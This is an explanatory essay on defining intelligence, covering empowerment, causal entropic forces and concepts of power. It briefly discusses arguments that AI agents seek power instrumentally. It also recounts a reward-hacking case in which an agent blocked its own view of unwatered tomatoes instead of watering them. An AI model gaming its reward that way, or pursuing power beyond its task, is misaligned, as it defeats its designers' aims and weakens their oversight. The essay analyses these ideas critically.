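# Is intelligence the power to keep options open? Empowerment, rival definitions, and the difference between intelligence and power

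## What a definition of intelligence is for, and the concepts needed to judge one

In everyday use, intelligence means the ability to learn, reason, plan and solve problems. No definition of it is generally accepted. Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites a survey that found hundreds of definitions. Psychologists want one that makes sense of test scores, while AI researchers want one that could also apply to a machine.

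Some ideas about intelligence tie it to control over the future. Since 2005, some researchers have measured this control under the name *empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013). In his public talk *A new equation for intelligence* (2013), the physicist Alex Wissner-Gross went further and proposed that intelligence is the maximising of future options. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. Critics object that this definition only renames power.

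The choice of definition changes who counts as intelligent. Suppose a gifted mathematician is in prison and a dull heir has a fortune. If intelligence is having options, the heir has more of it, and the mathematician regains some when she is released. If intelligence is the ability to reason, her release doesn't affect how intelligent she is.

The choice of definition also affects what follows from calling a system "more intelligent". Wang considers superintelligence, the idea of machines so far above the human level that people could neither understand nor control them. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines will probably overtake people, because their set keeps growing while the human set stays roughly the same. If intelligence is instead a set of principles for making good decisions, a machine built on those principles is intelligent in the way people are,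 its builders understand the principles, and Wang sees no higher level of intelligence for it to reach. He grants that such a machine might still be more powerful than people at some problems. This is a large concession, because a machine that beats everyone at everything important is just as worrying whether or not it is called "superintelligent".

Some researchers avoid the word "intelligence". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a paper on the large language models behind chatbots, uses "capability" instead, meaning what a system can do under a stated test procedure. This is sensible for comparing how well two programs write software. It is less useful for asking whether intelligence brings power, because that question is about whatever explains success on many tests, including tests nobody has written yet.

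### Four tests of a definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a concept that is too vague for the task at hand with a more exact one. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) describes this as first using clear cases and informal remarks to specify which use of the word is at issue, and then giving rules for the new concept. Carnap proposed four tests for the result, and Wang applies them to intelligence.

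Closeness to ordinary use keeps the definition on its subject. If a definition could not even apply to a normal human being, Wang would reject it however good it was in other ways, because it would be about something else. (There is a limit at the other end as well. Most people do not think a program that sorts lists is intelligent, so a definition that lets it in is too broad.)

People could describe temperature more exactly once they moved from "warm" to "warmer than" and then to "25 degrees". Two people who disagree about whether a room is warm can still agree on the thermometer reading. The test of exactness counts against defining intelligence with equally vague words, such as "mind" or "thinking".

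A concept is fruitful when many general statements are true of the things it covers. Carnap's example is the concept of a fish, which in everyday use once included whales. Biologists replaced it with a narrower concept, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. Fishmongers didn't need the change, but biologists did, because the narrower concept supports more such statements.

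Simplicity is easiest to see in mineralogy, where a mineral counts as harder than any mineral it scratches. Anyone with two stones can apply this single rule. Carnap gave simplicity the least weight and used it to choose between definitions that did well enough on the other tests.

All four are matters of degree, and they conflict. With the whale, biologists gave up some closeness to ordinary use in exchange for fruitfulness. Wang compares the final choice to a weighted sum in which each researcher sets the weights subjectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, points out that on this view no replacement is the correct one, only better or worse for a purpose. One plainly worse definition that people have used is that AI means getting computers to solve problems that only human minds can solve. Once a computer solves such a problem,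 the problem no longer fits the definition, so AI becomes "whatever hasn't been done yet", an old line that Wang quotes.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to this whole method because to replace one concept with another is "to change the subject", which leaves the puzzle about the old concept unsolved. Carnap replied that many such puzzles arise from the looseness of ordinary words and disappear when the words are made precise. Strawson's objection has more force than usual when the concept is intelligence. If "intelligent" is defined as "keeps options open", people who hear that machines will soon be more intelligent than they are will still imagine machines that reason better than they do, which the definition gives them no grounds to expect. Closeness to ordinary use should therefore count heavily wherever the conclusions will be stated in ordinary language.

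Wang notes that sellers often call a product "intelligent" when they mean "more powerful", and he excludes that use from the core meaning of intelligence. He may well be right, but he gives little argument for this, and people who think intelligence and power are hard to separate will want more.

### Power to do things and power over people

"Power" is about as contested as "intelligence". Political theorists disagree over whether it is an ability to do something or control over somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) collects the classic definitions. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the present means to some future good. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined it as a relation in which A has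 power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do.

Power to do something is different from power over someone. A hospital director who decides which patients a surgeon sees has power over the surgeon, but might lack the surgeon's power to take out an appendix.

Philosophers also disagree about how the power to do things relates to power over others. Amy Allen and Steven Lukes treat power over others as one ability among many, the ability to impose one's will. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two concepts differ in kind. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that they are aspects of one concept, because the power to do things is also a matter of social relations.

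Allen and Lukes's usage is convenient for comparing power with intelligence because it defines power as the ability to bring about outcomes, whatever the source of that ability, and treats power over people as one kind. Lukes stresses that a person can have a power and never use it. The drawback of this broad usage is that a finding about one kind of power can easily be mistaken for a finding about another. For example, a talent for chemistry may enable someone to make a new drug without giving her power over other people.

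### Three claims about intelligence and power

Three different claims about intelligence and power tend to travel together.

The identity claim is that intelligence *is* the maximising of options or power. Wissner-Gross makes this claim explicitly, describing intelligence as a physical process that tries to "maximize future freedom of action". He also suggests that the urge to control possible futures comes first and that general intelligence may emerge from it, whereas in the usual story machines become intelligent and then try to take over. This is slightly at odds with the identity claim, because intelligence can't emerge from that urge if the two are the same thing.

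The seeking claim is that intelligent agents *tend to seek* options or power as a means to their other goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version, which is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain aims because those aims would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes between power being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The degree of power-seeking also matters. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob for money, and hardly anyone is trying to rule the world.

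The bringing claim is that intelligence *tends to bring* power to whoever has it, whether or not they seek it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a qualified form of the seeking claim. He treats the claim that a superhuman AI agent would probably succeed in getting power as a separate premise, one of several that might be used to argue from power-seeking to catastrophe.

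The seeking claim and the bringing claim can each be true without the other. Suppose everyone in an office agrees on who the quick learners are. If the quick learners all apply for promotion but the owner promotes only his relatives, the seeking claim is true in that office and the bringing claim is false. If they would rather go home at five than seek promotion, but the owner notices good work and promotes them anyway, the bringing claim is true and the seeking claim is false. In both cases, the staff could tell who was quick without checking who had applied or been promoted, which counts against the identity claim.

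Suppose the identity claim is true, and "maximising power" means trying to keep options open. The cleverest person in the office is then by definition the one who works hardest at that. The seeking claim follows, but the bringing claim does not, because the owner may still promote his nephews. But "maximising power" could also mean having the most power. The cleverest person in the building is then the owner, however well or badly he thinks. Intelligence and power go together by definition, but the seeking claim can be false, because he may have inherited the firm without ever wanting it. The two meanings are easy to confuse, and anyone who confuses them will count evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

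### Agents, policies and horizons

People on all sides of these disputes describe behaviour with the same few terms. An *agent* is a thing that acts, and its *environment* is everything its actions affect. For example, a bicycle courier in a town sees a junction and picks a turning, and her choice changes what she sees next. Salge and colleagues call this cycle the perception-action loop.

Her *policy* is the rule she uses to choose, such as taking the shortest route unless a street is closed. It covers every situation she might meet, including those she never meets. Tarsney calls much the same thing a strategy and allows it to involve chance, so at a given junction the rule may specify one turning or assign probabilities to several.

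*Reward* is a numerical score for how well things are going, such as one point per parcel delivered. AI researchers often train agents to collect as much of it as possible over time. An agent can score well without doing what its designers wanted. Thorstad retells a case in which designers rewarded an agent for having few unwatered tomatoes in view. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

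The *horizon* is how far into the future a measure extends, in steps or in time. An hour spent mending the brakes is wasted if only tonight's deliveries count, but worthwhile if the whole year's do. The number of options a position offers also depends on the horizon. A side street in the centre may offer the most options to someone who has five minutes, while the motorway junction may offer the most to someone who has all day.

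*Position* is what an agent has apart from its mind: body, resources, tools, authority, access and allies. If the courier gets a van and her mind stays the same, she can deliver a piano. Her *option set*, the outcomes she could bring about from her current situation, has grown, and so has her power, but she is no cleverer. Any measure that rises when she gets the van therefore at least partly measures position.

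### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Some measures of control over the future are expressed in *bits*, a unit from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. One bit is the amount a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Two bits are enough to identify one of four equally likely possibilities, and three bits are enough to identify one of eight.

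*Entropy* measures uncertainty in the same unit. It is the average amount of information a person gains by seeing the outcome. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p$, the entropy is $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict, and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0.

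*Mutual information* is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. It equals the initial uncertainty about $Y$, written $H(Y)$, minus the uncertainty that remains once $X is known, written $H(Y|X)$, so $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)$. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains these ideas with pictures, starting from basic probability.

Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether a lamp's switch is set to "on" or "off". Before anyone looks, the uncertainty about the lamp is 1 bit. If the wiring is sound, a person who knows the switch setting has no uncertainty left about the lamp, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the wiring is faulty and the lamp does the opposite of what the switch is set to one time in ten, knowing the setting leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. *An Introductory Review of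 Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) gives the general formula for this calculation, which the table applies to other error rates.

| How often the lamp does the opposite | Uncertainty left (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 time in 4 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 1 | 0 |
| Always | 0 | 1 |

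A switch that works nine times in ten carries only about half a bit, so a little unreliability removes a lot of information. The switch in the bottom row, which is wired exactly backwards, still carries a full bit, because anyone who knows about the wiring can have light or dark at will. Mutual information measures how reliably a choice shows up in a result. It doesn't measure whether anybody wanted the result or how important it is, so one bit of control over a lamp counts the same as one bit of control over a dam.

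The mutual information also depends on how people use the switch. If nobody ever touches it, the mutual information is zero even with perfect wiring, because the switch's position never varies. To measure what a person *could* do with the switch, we take the highest mutual information that any pattern of use would give. Engineers call this maximum the *channel capacity*. Empowerment is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it later senses.

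## Empowerment: control over the future measured in bits

Programmers who want a machine to choose sensibly usually write it a utility function, a rule that scores situations by how desirable they are. But somebody has to design and adjust a new function for every task. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single function that would suit any agent. Their reason for thinking one might exist was biological. An animal can't learn from a fatal mistake, and populations are often small, so selection through deaths seems too slow to fit behaviour to every situation. A species would adapt faster if its members could sense whether their situation was getting better or worse well before it killed them.

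Such a function would have to be local, meaning that an agent could calculate it from what it knows of its surroundings alone. It would also have to be universal, so that one formula covered both a bacterium and a person. Klyubin and colleagues found a hint in what different creatures pursue. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Strategy in the board game Othello also improved greatly once players began to count their "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

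Klyubin and colleagues' slogan is "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and they use empowerment to measure how open an agent's options are. Decades earlier, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster proposed a similar rule as a maxim of ethics: act always so as to increase the number of choices.

### What the definition says

An agent's control over the future depends on how much of its choice shows up in what happens later, so counting its actions is not enough to measure that control. If a hundred buttons all ring the same bell, the person at the buttons has no more control than she would have with one. A count also ignores that the same action can have different results on different occasions.

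Klyubin and colleagues count two results as different only if the agent can tell them apart with its own sensors. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right have the same result for an agent that sees only the page, but different results for one that also feels which hand moved.

The *n-step empowerment* of an agent when the world is in state $r$ is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid r)$$

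Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, where $n$ is the horizon, and $S_{t+n}$ is the agent's sensor reading after the last action. $I$ is the mutual information between $A^n$ and $S_{t+n}$, in bits. $p(a^n)$ is a probability distribution over the possible action sequences, and the maximum over all such distributions is a channel capacity.

Taking the maximum can make a large difference. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picked its actions with equal probability, it would nearly always end up in the same state, and the mutual information would be only 0.08 bits. But the agent can reach two states, and if it picks the last action half the time, the mutual information rises to 1 bit. That is the maximum,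 so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit.

Empowerment measures what an agent *could* do, not what it actually does. An agent that seeks empowerment computes the empowerment of each state it could move to next and goes to the one with the highest value, rather than picking actions at random.

Most researchers also assume that the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing the results along the way. This keeps the calculation manageable. Salge and colleagues expect it to make little difference in most cases, though they cite an example in which letting the agent react during the sequence increased its empowerment. The assumption is odd if the goal is to measure intelligence, since reacting well to the unexpected is a good part of what people mean by the word.

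### An example on a grid

Suppose an agent lives on a grid of square cells. At each step it can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. If it walks into a wall, it doesn't move. Its sensors report which cell it is in.

In this world every sequence of actions leads to exactly one cell. Anyone who knows the sequence knows the final cell, so the mutual information between the two is the entropy of the final cell. That entropy is largest when all the reachable cells are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by choosing one route to each cell and giving every route the same probability. The entropy of $N$ equally likely cells is $\log_2 N$ bits. In a world without chance, then, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can bring about.

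There are 25 two-step sequences, but many end in the same cell. North then east, for example, leads to the same cell as east then north. In open space the agent can reach 13 cells, so its empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. In a corner it can reach only 6, which gives 2.58 bits. The table shows the same calculation for other horizons, in a room large enough that the far walls don't matter.

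| Steps | Action sequences | Cells from open space | Cells from beside a wall | Cells from a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 (2.32 bits) | 4 (2.00 bits) | 3 (1.58 bits) |
| 2 | 25 | 13 (3.70 bits) | 9 (3.17 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 (5.93 bits) | 36 (5.17 bits) | 21 (4.39 bits) |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 (7.79 bits) | 121 (6.92 bits) | 66 (6.04 bits) |

An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore move from the corner to the middle of the room, even though nobody told it the middle is a good place to be.

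Now suppose a gale blows across the grid. Whatever the agent chooses, the wind moves it north, south, east or west or leaves it where it is, each with a probability of one in five. After two steps in open space, it could still be in any of the same 13 cells. Some cells are likelier than others, and the uncertainty about where it will end up is 3.54 bits. Knowing the agent's actions doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so its empowerment is 3.54 − 3.54 = 0 bits. The agent has many possible futures but can't influence which one happens. A measure that rewards variety in the future as such, like causal path entropy, doesn't distinguish between this variety and control.

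A weaker wind that overrides the agent's choice half the time still cuts one-step empowerment in open space from 2.32 bits to 0.55. Two options that always worked would give the agent more, at 1 bit.

### How to compute it, and why long horizons are expensive

Where chance plays no part, computing empowerment is just counting. Otherwise someone has to find the best distribution over action sequences, and the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It begins by giving every sequence the same probability. For each sequence $a_\nu$ it then calculates

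$$d_\nu = \sum_s p(s \mid a_\nu) \ln \frac{p(s \mid a_\nu)}{p(s)}$$

which measures how far the outcomes of that sequence differ from the average outcomes under the current probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each sequence by $e^{d_\nu}$, rescales the results so that they add up to one, and repeats the process until the answer settles. Sequences with distinctive outcomes gain probability and redundant ones lose it.

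For the 100 actions, one round is enough. The odd action starts with probability 1/100 and has $d = \ln 100$, so its weight becomes 1. The weights of the other 99 also sum to 1. After rescaling, the odd action has probability 1/2 and the other 99 share the remaining 1/2.

Empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many possible action sequences. With $k$ actions and $n$ steps there are $k^n$ sequences, and Jung and colleagues report that the computation in each round of their method grows with the square of that number. Five actions and ten steps give nearly ten million sequences, whose square is about 95 trillion. To reduce the computation, Jung and colleagues made the agent hold each action for several steps of the simulation. Another method, which Salge and colleagues call "impoverished empowerment", keeps only the few sequences that add most to the total and builds longer ones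 from where those end.

Empowerment can be infinite when actions and observations are continuous quantities, such as angles and speeds. An agent that could set a dial to any real number and read it back perfectly could pass an unlimited amount of information through the dial. Noise in real motors and sensors prevents this, but in a simulation the researcher has to decide how much noise to add.

### Horizon, senses and other agents

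The choice of horizon can change which places have the highest empowerment. At a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny cell, where it can move only one step in any direction before reaching a wall, has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, used a maze of 100 cells as its test world. With horizons of several steps, the cells with the highest empowerment were roughly those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. This is useful because the agent learned something about the whole maze by looking only a few steps ahead. The result depends on the maze being similar throughout, since a cliff just past the horizon would not affect the agent's empowerment.

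A very long horizon is no better. Given 100 steps, the agent could reach any cell from any other, so its empowerment would be 6.64 bits everywhere and it would have no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", where an agent can do everything from anywhere and so gets no guidance from empowerment. An agent whose sensors record every action it has ever taken has the same problem.

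Klyubin and colleagues showed how an agent's senses affect its empowerment by putting a box on an open grid and looking five steps ahead. Without the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that the agent can't move gets in its way, and empowerment near it drops to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is again 5.93 bits everywhere, because it counts only the effects that the agent can sense.

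This makes empowerment narrower than power in the sense of the ability to bring about outcomes. A donor who pays for a well in a village she will never hear from again changes a lot in the world, but none of it adds to her empowerment.

An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows. Suppose a lamp's switch is as likely to work backwards as forwards, and a person doesn't know which. The switch's position then tells her nothing about whether the lamp will be on, so her empowerment is 0 bits. Once she learns how the switch is wired, her empowerment is 1 bit, though the lamp hasn't changed. Salge and colleagues state the general result that, averaged over situations, an agent that can tell which situation it is in has at least as much empowerment as one that can't.

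When several agents share a world, they affect one another's empowerment. Salge and colleagues summarise simulations by Philippe Capdepuy and others in which every agent selfishly maximised its own empowerment. In some set-ups, one agent could gain empowerment only if another lost it, while in others all of them had plenty. Whether maximising empowerment leads to a struggle for power over others therefore depends on the situation.

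### Evolving senses and limbs

Other early experiments used empowerment to design bodies. In Klyubin and colleagues' simulation, a source in the middle of an endless grid gave off a signal that weakened with distance. The agent could stay put or move one cell. Its sensor had up to 20 sampling points around its body and indicated only which point received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the layout of these points over 1,000 generations, selecting only for high four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each point.

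The best layout depended on the agent's distance from the source. Near the source, the points formed a cluster from which the agent could tell roughly where it was relative to the source. Farther out, the sensor worked more like a compass and gave only the direction of the source. Empowerment was 4.32 bits at the source, the maximum for a sensor with 20 possible readings, and fell to 2.81 bits at the farthest place tested.

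The researchers then fixed a sensor with 16 readings and let the agent's movements evolve instead, allowing jumps of up to four cells in each direction. Close to the source, four kinds of jump were enough to reach the maximum of 4 bits. Far away, where the agent couldn't reach the other side of the source in time, the algorithm reduced the set to two or three. Many different sets of movements did equally well, while the best sensors were mostly the same each time. Salge and colleagues report that Klyubin and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that an agent has to take information in whatever form it comes in, but is free to choose its own actions.

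These results show that empowerment can adapt a body to its environment without anyone specifying what the body is for, but not that the body is useful. Klyubin and colleagues point out that if an animal in total darkness could produce a flash of light and see it, the animal would keep both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they were useful.

### Balancing without a goal

Jung and colleagues tried empowerment on three simulated control problems normally used to test learning algorithms. The algorithm usually receives a reward for reaching a target, but here the agent had no reward or target. In the first round of experiments, it knew how each action would change the state of the system (the dynamics), and at every step it took the action that led to the state with the highest empowerment.

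One problem was a pole attached to a motor too weak to lift it in a single swing. The agent had five levels of force and looked three decisions ahead, which gave it 125 sequences to compare. The pole started out hanging straight down. The agent swung it back and forth until it had enough energy, then brought it upright and kept it there. The agent behaved much like a controller the researchers had optimised specifically for this task.

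Another was a bicycle moving at 10 kilometres an hour, which the agent could steer or lean. A tip of more than 12 degrees counted as a fall, and no action had any effect after that, so empowerment was zero. The agent kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its failures were falls that no rider could have avoided.

The hardest case was the acrobot, a two-part figure like a gymnast on a high bar with a motor only at the hips. It swung itself up into a handstand and stayed there. Full force in one direction or the other is too crude for balancing, so the researchers gave the agent a ready-made "balance" action, which they had worked out with standard control theory and which is useful only very near the handstand. The agent still had to get itself there and discover that the action was worth using.

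In a later experiment, the agent had to learn the pole's dynamics from experience, with a bonus for trying actions whose effects it was unsure of. Its behaviour settled after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm with the goal of reaching the upright position, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the possible states, but it eventually scored somewhat better on that goal. The comparison is slightly biased towards empowerment, because RMAX also had to discover the goal and used a different method to learn how the pole moved.

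Jung and colleagues argue that a goal-free agent does what people wanted in these tasks because they are all survival problems. Each has some state, such as a fallen bicycle, from which the agent can do little or nothing, and most of the task is avoiding that state. They accept that empowerment would fail if someone wanted the pole held at an odd angle, though they think this would be an unnatural thing to want.

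That answer seems right but incomplete, because what counts as "natural" depends on the motor. Salge and colleagues report that with a stronger motor, the same method can leave the pole hanging at the bottom. The agent can reach everything it needs to from there, so it gains nothing by balancing. People who watch it balance the pole with a weak motor may think it has understood the task, when its preferred state only happens to match theirs. Jung and colleagues also chose the horizon and the amount of noise for each problem by trial and error, looking for the shortest horizon that gave the desired effect. Choosing these settings reintroduced some of the task-by-task design that empowerment was supposed to remove.

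### What its authors claim for it

The people who developed the measure do not claim that intelligence *is* empowerment. Salge and colleagues start by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how a corkscrew would change their lives. They seem to be relying on a general preference for being prepared. Empowerment is a proxy for this preparedness, which is itself a proxy for fitness, an organism's prospects of surviving and reproducing.

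They set out three hypotheses:

- Organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment.
- Evolution tends to increase the empowerment of organisms.
- Empowerment gives artificial agents a motive that needs no task and is helpful for many tasks.

They say the work so far does not settle any of them. They suggest that animals may act as though they calculate empowerment, but do not claim that animals actually do so. They also warn that an artificial agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state someone wants if that state is not a highly empowered one.

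A proxy is much weaker than a definition. If a well-prepared animal dies anyway, the proxy was wrong in that case but may still be a good guide in general. A definition of intelligence, however, is bad if it gives a high score to anything that clearly isn't intelligent.

Empowerment does give such scores. Two agents with the same body, senses and information, in the same place, have the same empowerment, even if one is brilliant and the other always walks into the wall. Empowerment also rises when the courier gets her van. So it mostly measures position. A clever agent may be better at estimating its empowerment and at getting to places where it has more, but the formula leaves out the agent's policy because it takes the maximum over all ways of acting.

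### Empowerment per joule, and plasticity

A recent proposal brings the measure closer to intelligence, at least in name. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, suggest reporting two figures for the efficiency of a physical system. One is how many bits of structure about its environment the system learns for each joule of energy. The other is empowerment per joule:

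$$\eta = \sup_{p(a)} \frac{I(A; O)}{\mathbb{E}[c(A)]}$$

where $O$ is what the system observes at the end of the horizon, $c(A)$ is the energy that a sequence of actions costs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. (The "sup" is in effect a maximum.) If two robot arms can each reach four distinguishable positions, both have 2 bits of empowerment. If one uses 1 joule on average and the other 4, they score 2 bits and half a bit per joule.

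The figure depends heavily on which energy use is counted. If the energy used while waiting is left out, a system may seem to exert control without using any, so Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting all the energy the system uses during the episode, including for computing, sensing and idling. They also recommend stating the horizon and the precision of the sensors, since both change the figure. Their one worked example compares two language models and covers only learning.

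They say that they are not offering a "universal intelligence score", and that empowerment describes what a body and its surroundings make possible, whichever controller is used. This reading is sensible, but it makes "physical intelligence" a slightly misleading label for the control half of the pair, because a more efficient motor would raise that half of the score without any change to the mind.

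In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), David Abel and colleagues define plasticity as how much an agent's observations affect what it later does. This reverses empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions affect what it later observes, and they use the same kind of information measure for both. For example, an actor who keeps to the script whatever the audience does has no plasticity during the performance.

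Their main result is that an agent can't in general have as much of both as it could have of either one. For example, if a lookout lights a beacon exactly when she sees a ship, her actions depend entirely on what she has seen, so they add nothing of her own to what happens next. If she lit it whenever she liked, she would have more influence over events, but what she saw would have less influence over her. This tradeoff makes it harder to equate intelligence with control over the future, because learning from experience is part of intelligence in the ordinary sense, and an agent can only learn if what it observes changes what it does.

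## Causal entropic forces: intelligence as maximising future freedom of action

Wissner-Gross, unlike the researchers who developed empowerment, defined intelligence as keeping options open. He came to the idea from physics. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Wissner-Gross and Freer derived a force that pushes a system towards states from which more futures are possible. In computer simulations, this force made simple objects do things that look intelligent, such as balancing a pole.

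### How the force works

A stretched rubber band pulls back mostly because its long molecules have far more crumpled shapes than straight ones, and random jostling tends to crumple them. Physicists call this pull an entropic force. It points in the direction where entropy rises fastest, and its strength is the temperature times the steepness of that rise.

Wissner-Gross and Freer apply the same formula to whole futures instead of present shapes. A path is everything the system does from now until a time $\tau$. The *causal path entropy* of the present state is

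$$S_c(X, \tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t) \mid x(0)) \, \ln \Pr(x(t) \mid x(0)) \; \mathcal{D}x(t)$$

Here $\Pr(x(t) \mid x(0))$ is the probability that the system follows the path $x(t)$ if it starts in its present state $x(0)$. The integral adds up the contributions of all possible paths, and $k_B$ is a constant that converts the result into physical units. This is the entropy of a coin toss with paths in place of heads and tails, so it is high when many different paths are about equally likely. The *causal entropic force* is

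$$F(X_0, \tau) = T_c \, \nabla_X S_c(X, \tau) \big|_{X_0}$$

where $\nabla_X S_c$ is the slope of the causal path entropy at the present state $X_0$.

The formula has two free parameters, the horizon $\tau$ and the "causal path temperature" $T_c$, which sets the strength of the force and is not a physical temperature. Both must be large enough for interesting behaviour to appear. With a hanging pole, for instance, the force has to be strong enough to lift the pole, and the horizon has to be longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

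The force vanishes as the time horizon shrinks to zero. It also vanishes when the dynamics are the same everywhere, because no place is then better than another, and when the system and its environment are deterministic, because each state then has only one possible future.

The simulations therefore need some randomness. A heat bath gives the object a random kick at regular intervals, and the force on it works out as

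$$F_j(X_0, \tau) = -\frac{2T_c}{T_r} \int f_j(0) \, \Pr(x(t) \mid x(0)) \, \ln \Pr(x(t) \mid x(0)) \; \mathcal{D}x(t)$$

where $f_j(0)$ is the first kick and $T_r$ is the temperature of the bath. In words, the computer imagines many futures that start with different kicks. It averages those first kicks, gives more weight to the ones that lead to more diverse futures, and pushes the object in the resulting direction.

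### Four simulations

In the first simulation, the force acted on a particle in a two-dimensional box and pushed it to the centre, the place farthest from the walls. Under random drift alone, the particle's average position would approach the centre over time, but its most likely position would stay where it started. The walls, which the modellers built in, are the only thing that makes one place in the box different from another.

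The second system was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, which swung the pole up and kept it upright. From there the cart needs little energy to send the pole to any other angle. Whirling the pole round would also produce many angles, but it would favour one direction of spin and so reduce the variety of motion. Jung and colleagues had already obtained similar behaviour from empowerment. Besides a suitable strength and horizon, the modellers supplied an exact description of how the cart and pole move, because the force is calculated from the system's true dynamics. That is a lot of help, since much of what makes a task hard for an animal is finding out what its actions will do. (Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might sample possible futures from a model they have learned.)

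The third was a puzzle based on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disk stood for the animal. One small disk lay within its reach, and a second sat in a tube too narrow for the large disk to enter. The force acted on the large disk, which knocked the first small disk into the tube. That disk knocked the second one out, and the large disk could then push the second one around.

The modellers chose the sizes and the layout, but their more important choice was to count the path entropy of all the moving parts, not just the one that the force pushes. A disk stuck in a tube adds little variety to the possible futures and a free one adds a lot, so the force favours freeing it. Nothing in the simulation makes one disk a tool and another food, and a viewer could as easily give them other roles. The puzzle copies real animal experiments, so the modellers had those roles in mind beforehand.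 That is some defence of the interpretation, but the interpretation still comes from the people who designed the puzzle.

The last puzzle copied tests in which two animals must pull both ends of a rope together to get food. Two disks in separate compartments could push down on handles joined by a string, which ran round a bar with a target disk on it. The modellers set the masses and the drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling separately, and placed the disks unevenly so that their timing had to be coordinated. When the force acted on both disks, they lined up, pushed down in tandem and brought the target within reach.

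In Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula, the force on each of the two disks is a slope of the same quantity, the path entropy of the whole system, although they describe the forces as independent. The simulation therefore doesn't include the conflict of interest that two hungry chimpanzees have to overcome, since each would like to eat all the food.

### From a first step to a unified theory

Wissner-Gross and Freer make fairly careful claims in their paper. They propose "a first step" towards a physical relationship between intelligence and entropy, and say their results suggest a "potentially general" model of adaptive behaviour. Their boldest claim is that, to the best of their knowledge, no simple physical process had passed such animal tests before.

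Wissner-Gross was much less careful in public. "We basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence," he told Inside Science in *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013). In the same article, Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute called the paper a provocative and honest attempt to address big questions. The computer scientist Jeff Clune wanted to understand the mechanism better and had some reservations, though he thought they might come from differences in jargon.

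In *Intelligence As a Property*, an essay for the website Edge, Wissner-Gross argues that upright walking, tool use and cooperation are side effects of a process that tries to maximise future freedom of action. He concludes that scientists should stop treating intelligence as a property, because such a process exists only over a stretch of time. The evidence is the cart and pole, which researchers use as a simple model of walking, and the two disk puzzles. These show that the force can produce roughly these kinds of behaviour in systems built to allow it, but they provide no evidence that it is why people walk upright.

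### Diverse futures without control

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, call Wissner-Gross and Freer's idea "a very similar action principle" to their own. They see a difference in motivation, because Wissner-Gross and Freer's idea comes from a conjecture in physics about entropy production rather than from evolution and psychology.

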